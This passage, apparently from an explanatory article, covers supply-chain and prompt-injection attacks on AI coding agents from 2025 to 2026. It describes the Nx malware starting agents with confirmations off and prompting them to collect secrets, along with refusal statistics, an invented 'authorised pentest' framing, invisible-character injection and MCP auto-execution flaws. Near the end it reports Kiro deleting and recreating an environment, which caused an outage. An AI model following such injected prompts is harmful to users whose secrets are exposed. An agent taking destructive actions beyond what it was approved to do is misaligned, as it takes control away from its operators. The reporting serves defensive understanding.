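The research organisation MITRE uses the term more broadly. Its *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, divides the case into seven techniques, including supply-chain compromise and direct prompt injection, in which the attacker's prompt goes straight to the model. MITRE has a separate entry for instructions hidden in material such as a PDF. Of the seven, "Deploy AI Agent" fits this case best. Its definition, as copied on PromptRiskDB, covers attackers who launch an agent themselves, perhaps with excessive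 permissions and with user interaction turned off, and so lose some control over it.

In its last step, MITRE states that the prompt caused the agent to delete files and cloud resources. This is wrong, or at least badly worded, because it contradicts AWS's finding and has no support from Wiz or Koi.

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) distinguishes an uncompromised model that follows hostile text from ordinary malicious code in a software package. Matsuoka warns that the two can leave the same traces but need different defences, which is why the labels matter. The attack on Amazon's extension was closer to ordinary malicious code, with a prompt as its payload.

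Matsuoka also argues that harm from agents depends on several conditions holding together, and that separate evidence for each condition does not show that the whole chain would work. In this case, the attacker got a destructive prompt into a trusted release and onto users' machines, where a defect in the payload stopped it. That makes the case a near miss, but with an important gap in the evidence, because it is unknown whether the model would have obeyed the prompt.

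### What AWS has not answered

Nobody has publicly identified the late-June pull request that the attacker described. Bargury searched for it under lkmanka58's name without finding it, and later added that he had found no deleted pull requests from June. A pull request almost certainly existed, because the technique AWS says the attacker used begins with one. SC Media dates the request to 13 July, apparently confusing it with the commits.

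After both bulletins came out, Bargury put five questions to AWS through The Stack, and the first was partly about the missing pull request. AWS has added little since. Its most relevant later statements date from January 2026, when it published *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) about a related flaw that Wiz had found.

| Bargury's question | What AWS has published |
|---|---|
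| When did the attacker take the tokens, and through which pull requests? | No date and no pull requests |
| What permissions did the token have, and did it cover more than one repository? | Write access, "inappropriately scoped", and the names of two repositories; no full list of permissions |
| Which repositories were vulnerable, and for how long? | The two that the attacker reached, with no dates; in 2026, four more with the related flaw |
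| What did AWS ask GitHub to delete? | No answer |
| How did AWS find the theft, and what searches did it use? | Advice to check logs for unusual activity by CodeBuild's credentials; no searches |

The third question has the widest consequences. Bargury told The Stack that the CodeBuild problem extended well beyond the two repositories AWS named, and that he could see accounts doing reconnaissance. The Stack reported that several attackers appeared to know of the flaw. In a statement Wiz published in January 2026, AWS said it had audited its other public build environments, checked the logs of all its public builds and found that nobody except Wiz had used the later flaw. AWS has not published a similar finding for the technique the attacker used in 2025.

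## Later attacks, later flaws and the end of the product, August 2025 to December 2026

The July 2025 attack relied on both a build that exposed a powerful access token and an agent that could act without asking for approval. Both kinds of weakness caused problems again before the end of August.

### A second way into AWS's builds

In its bulletin of 25 July, AWS announced a protection in CodeBuild that makes it harder for submitted code to copy the build machine's memory. AWS acknowledged that submitted code could still access anything the build could, so it strongly advised customers against automatically building pull requests from untrusted contributors. Customers could turn automatic builds off, exclude pull requests from them, or restrict them to a list of trusted accounts. AWS also advised customers who had been building code from untrusted contributors to replace any token that had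 write permission, and to remove that permission wherever a project didn't need it.

The July attack prompted Wiz to check whether projects were using the lists of trusted accounts correctly. Wiz found four AWS repositories that built pull requests automatically and had public build settings:

- the AWS SDK for JavaScript (aws-sdk-js-v3)
- AWS Libcrypto (aws-lc)
- the Amazon Corretto Crypto Provider
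- the Registry of Open Data on AWS

All four projects had a list of approved maintainers, so at first they looked safe. But the lists identified people by their GitHub account numbers, and CodeBuild treated each list as a search pattern. The projects had not configured it to require an exact match, so it accepted any account number that contained an approved one. If 12345 was on the list, account 9123456 would also have passed. GitHub issues account numbers in sequence, and Wiz estimated that a new number containing any given six-digit one came up about every five days. Wiz waited for a suitable number and registered it.

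From there, Wiz used much the same method as the July attacker. It submitted a pull request to the JavaScript SDK that fixed a real problem but also contained code to steal the token. When the build started, the code read the token from the memory of a process that AWS's July protection didn't cover. The token belonged to an automation account with full administrator rights over the repository, and Wiz used it to make one of its own accounts an administrator. This makes the July attacker's unconfirmed claim to have received "admin credentials" a little more plausible, since AWS had given at least one of its build accounts those rights.

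An attacker could have done far more damage here than in July. AWS releases the JavaScript SDK weekly, and Wiz found it in 66% of cloud environments. The AWS Console, where customers manage their accounts, also uses it. Wiz stopped once it had control of the repository, without trying to take over the other three, and reported the problem on 25 August 2025.

AWS corrected the lists and revoked the token within 48 hours, and in September it protected the process it had missed. It also audited its other public builds. Both companies published their accounts on 15 January 2026. AWS maintains that these were "project-specific misconfigurations" and not a fault in CodeBuild. That is fair about the lists, because each project wrote its own, but less convincing about the token, which AWS had tried to protect in CodeBuild itself a month earlier. AWS had also recommended a list of trusted accounts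 as one of its remedies in July, and four of its own projects had got theirs wrong.

CodeBuild now has an approval step that can hold an outsider's pull request until a maintainer allows the build. AWS calls this an additional layer of defence. Wiz considers it the most robust protection available, because the token is still in memory and an attacker who gained more control of the build machine could bypass the safeguards there. Wiz also recommends giving each project its own token with the fewest possible permissions.

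### The Nx attack

The day after Wiz made its report, an attacker exploited a similar weakness in Nx, a popular tool for building software that is unrelated to AWS. Developers install Nx from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and malicious versions began to appear there on the evening of 26 August 2025.

The attack again began with a pull request. Strumpflohner explains for the Nx team in *S1ngularity* that the attacker put commands in the request's title, and an automated title check ran them with permission to change the repository. The attacker used that permission to start the project's publishing process with an altered script, which sent the attacker the npm publishing token. Kurmi (2025) adds in *s1ngularity* that the team already knew about the flaw and had removed the title check from the main branch, but older branches still contained it. The team had also underestimated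 the danger because the check itself had no access to secrets.

In July, the attacker had to wait four days for AWS to release the altered extension, but the Nx attacker could publish directly and released eight malicious versions of the main package in just over two hours. The packages lacked the signature that shows where a package was built, which helped the team recognise them as fake, but npm does not stop people from installing unsigned packages. npm removed the malicious versions of the main package a little over four hours after the first one appeared.

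The malware ran as soon as npm installed the package, on macOS and Linux but not on Windows. An ordinary script collected GitHub and npm tokens, along with the computer's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. The malware also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found any, it started them with confirmations switched off. For Amazon Q, it used the same two options as the July code. It prompted each agent to search the computer for files of likely interest, such as cryptocurrency wallets and configuration files, and write a list of them. The malware then uploaded what it had gathered to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

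Kurmi, writing for the security company StepSecurity, calls the Nx attack the first known case of attackers using developers' AI assistants in a supply-chain attack. The July attacker had already tried this, so Nx is better described as the first known case in which the agents received the prompt.

The agents did not reliably carry out the attack. In the first days, Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reported that the AI step had worked in "hundreds of cases". Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* later gave a more careful count, based on leaked data from over a thousand cases. About half the victims had at least one of the three tools, and only 5% had Amazon Q. Almost a quarter of the Claude runs ended in a refusal, and Wiz saw similar behaviour in Amazon Q, which uses Claude models. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because its default settings restricted it to the project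 folder.

Many of the other failures had ordinary causes. Some victims had run out of credit or had login problems, and in many cases the agent searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz concluded that the AI step got data out in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 files it found contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets.

GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked credentials, found a similar success rate: AI tools wrote the requested list on 95 of the 366 systems where the malware targeted them (26%). GitGuardian suggests that many of the tools refused, but Wiz's breakdown shows that refusals explain only some of the failures. The two success rates may not be directly comparable, because GitGuardian counted only machines with an AI tool, while Wiz does not define what it counted as a case.

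The attacker tried at least three versions of the prompt. One told the agent that it was carrying out an authorised penetration test, a simulated attack that an organisation commissions to find its own weaknesses. Wiz found that this wording led to refusals.

These results are the closest thing to evidence on whether a model would have obeyed the July prompt. They suggest that some copies of Amazon Q might have obeyed and others refused. But the Nx prompts asked only for a list of files, and two of the three told the agent not to change anything. The July prompt openly asked for destruction, so models might well have refused it more often.

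Most of the harm came from the ordinary script. According to Wiz, the first phase exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the repositories that exposed them. Wiz contacted over 50 major organisations affected by the attack, and the vast majority had not known about it.

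No one is known to have lost anything in the July compromise. The Nx attack did have victims, but it also supports the view that AI was not the main problem in either attack, because a conventional script stole the tokens that let the attackers do the most damage. The AI agents added a flexible search for other files, which produced little.

The Nx team's fixes are similar to what AWS and Wiz advised CodeBuild users to do. Strumpflohner reports that Nx no longer publishes with a stored npm token, a person must approve each release, and builds for outside contributors now always need approval.

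### Flaws in Amazon Q Developer itself

In both attacks, malicious code was already running on the computer and could start the agent directly. Researchers also found ways to misuse Amazon Q that required only a malicious file or project.

The security blog Embrace The Red described several flaws in August 2025, in a series called "The Month of AI Bugs". It showed that instructions hidden in a file could make agentic chat run an attacker's code or leak information, using shell commands that didn't need the user's approval. This is prompt injection in the strict sense. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* demonstrates a variant written in characters that a model can read but a person cannot see. This variant was less reliable than ordinary text because Claude models sometimes refused to follow it.

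According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), the attacks that ran code required an open chat session and deliberate access to the malicious file. On 17 July, the day it released the compromised version 1.84.0, AWS updated the agent to ask for confirmation before running the search and text commands involved. Another update on 29 July did the same for two network commands that could leak information. AWS fixed a related flaw in Kiro on 1 August, but the new confirmation applies only in Kiro's Supervised mode, not in the more independent Autopilot mode.

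AWS was not well prepared to receive these reports. On 5 July, Embrace The Red first wrote to an email address on the extension's GitHub page. AWS eventually directed the researcher to its vulnerability reporting programme, which did not yet cover its AI products. By 8 August AWS had marked the invisible-text flaw as fixed and said it would not publish an advisory, but it published one on 7 October. As with the July compromise, users got the fix well before a public explanation.

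In April 2026 Wiz found a more serious flaw, CVE-2026-12957, which attackers could exploit without manipulating the model. A project can contain a file that lists MCP servers for the agent to use. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* reports that Amazon Q started these servers without asking the developer for permission. Anyone who wrote the file could therefore run commands on the developer's computer. The servers also received the developer's environment variables, which often include AWS credentials. In Wiz's test, a command in the file used the developer's active AWS session.

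Wiz and AWS disagree about how much the victim had to do. Wiz writes that the victim only had to open the project and activate Amazon Q, and that the extension did not check whether the user trusted the project. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says the user also had to trust the workspace, VS Code's term for an open project, when prompted. Even if AWS is right that the attack needed this extra click, a developer who trusts a project enough to work on it has not necessarily agreed to run every program it specifies.

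INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12957* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10 on version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Amazon had rated the malicious code of July 2025 at 5.1. The higher score makes sense because this attack worked and the July code did not. However, The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* reports that Amazon has no evidence that anyone has exploited the 2026 flaw.

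AWS fixed the flaw on 12 May 2026, about three weeks after Wiz reported it, in version 1.65.0 of the language server, the component behind its editor plugins. Most installations update this component automatically. Amazon Q now warns users about an MCP server from a project and lets them reject it. AWS disclosed the flaw on 23 June, along with CVE-2026-12958, in which a link inside a malicious project could point outside the project folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) gives the second flaw the same score and says it could let an attacker write files there. AWS fixed it in language server 1.69.0 and advises users to update their plugins, to version 2.20 or later for VS Code.

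Wiz lists similar flaws in three other coding tools (Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf) and regards the automatic starting of MCP servers as an industry-wide problem.

### Retirement in favour of Kiro

AWS announced the end of Amazon Q Developer before it fixed the MCP flaw. It had been moving users towards Kiro, its newer coding environment and command-line tool, since the previous autumn. The 2025 dates below come from AWS's documentation, and the later ones come from its *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*.

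| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | AWS removes the documentation for the /dev agent, which agentic chat has replaced in the editor |
| 17 November 2025 | The Q CLI becomes the Kiro CLI |
| 30 April 2026 | AWS announces the end of support |
| 15 May 2026 | AWS closes new sign-ups |
| 29 May 2026 | AWS withdraws the Claude Opus 4.6 model from Amazon Q Developer Pro, the paid version |
| 30 April 2027 | Support ends for the editor plugins and paid subscriptions |

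The /dev agent thus disappeared from the editor's documentation six months after AWS announced its best SWE-bench score.

Existing customers can keep using the plugins until the final date, and companies with a subscription can still add users. AWS has promised to keep fixing critical bugs, but it offers the newest coding models only in Kiro. Amazon Q remains available in the AWS Console, on AWS's websites, in its mobile app, and in Slack and Microsoft Teams. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support* says Kiro has everything plugin users rely on, including inline suggestions and chat.

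AWS says it made the change because of what it has learned about developers' needs. It argues that the most useful AI tools do far more than generate and complete code. They must understand a whole project, including its architecture, requirements and tests, which AWS says requires a purpose-built environment. In Kiro, developers can write a structured description of what they want, and the agent uses it to plan, write and check the code.

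AWS did not give the July compromise as a reason for ending the product, and the timing suggests that it was not the main cause. AWS released a security fix for Kiro, the replacement, on 1 August 2025, nine days after the attack became public, so it must have been developing Kiro beforehand. The compromise may have made the Amazon Q name less attractive, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced the decision.

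How much an agent should be able to do unsupervised remains an open question after the move to Kiro. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report about an incident in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and it reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI, and said that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption was brief and affected one service, which helps customers track their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions.

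The explanations could both be true, since Kiro may have made a bad choice and the access controls may have let it carry that choice out. Engadget also reports Amazon's point that Kiro requests authorisation by default. That default helps only when someone is there to answer, and AWS has since built tools for longer unattended work. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system, announced that summer, in which several agents can investigate incidents or move software to new platforms without active supervision. Agents working this way rely more on the permissions people give them in advance.

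At re:Invent on 30 November 2026, AWS presented Kiro Crews as a shared workspace where agents learn from each other's successes and mistakes. According to *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (Wheatley, 2026), AWS also introduced Project Code Confidence, which combines language models with mathematical proof tools to find rare bugs. It is available only in early access, but AWS has tried it on 22 open-source projects and found numerous flaws, including some that could have caused data loss. At the time of the event, the Amazon Q Developer plugins had five months of support left.
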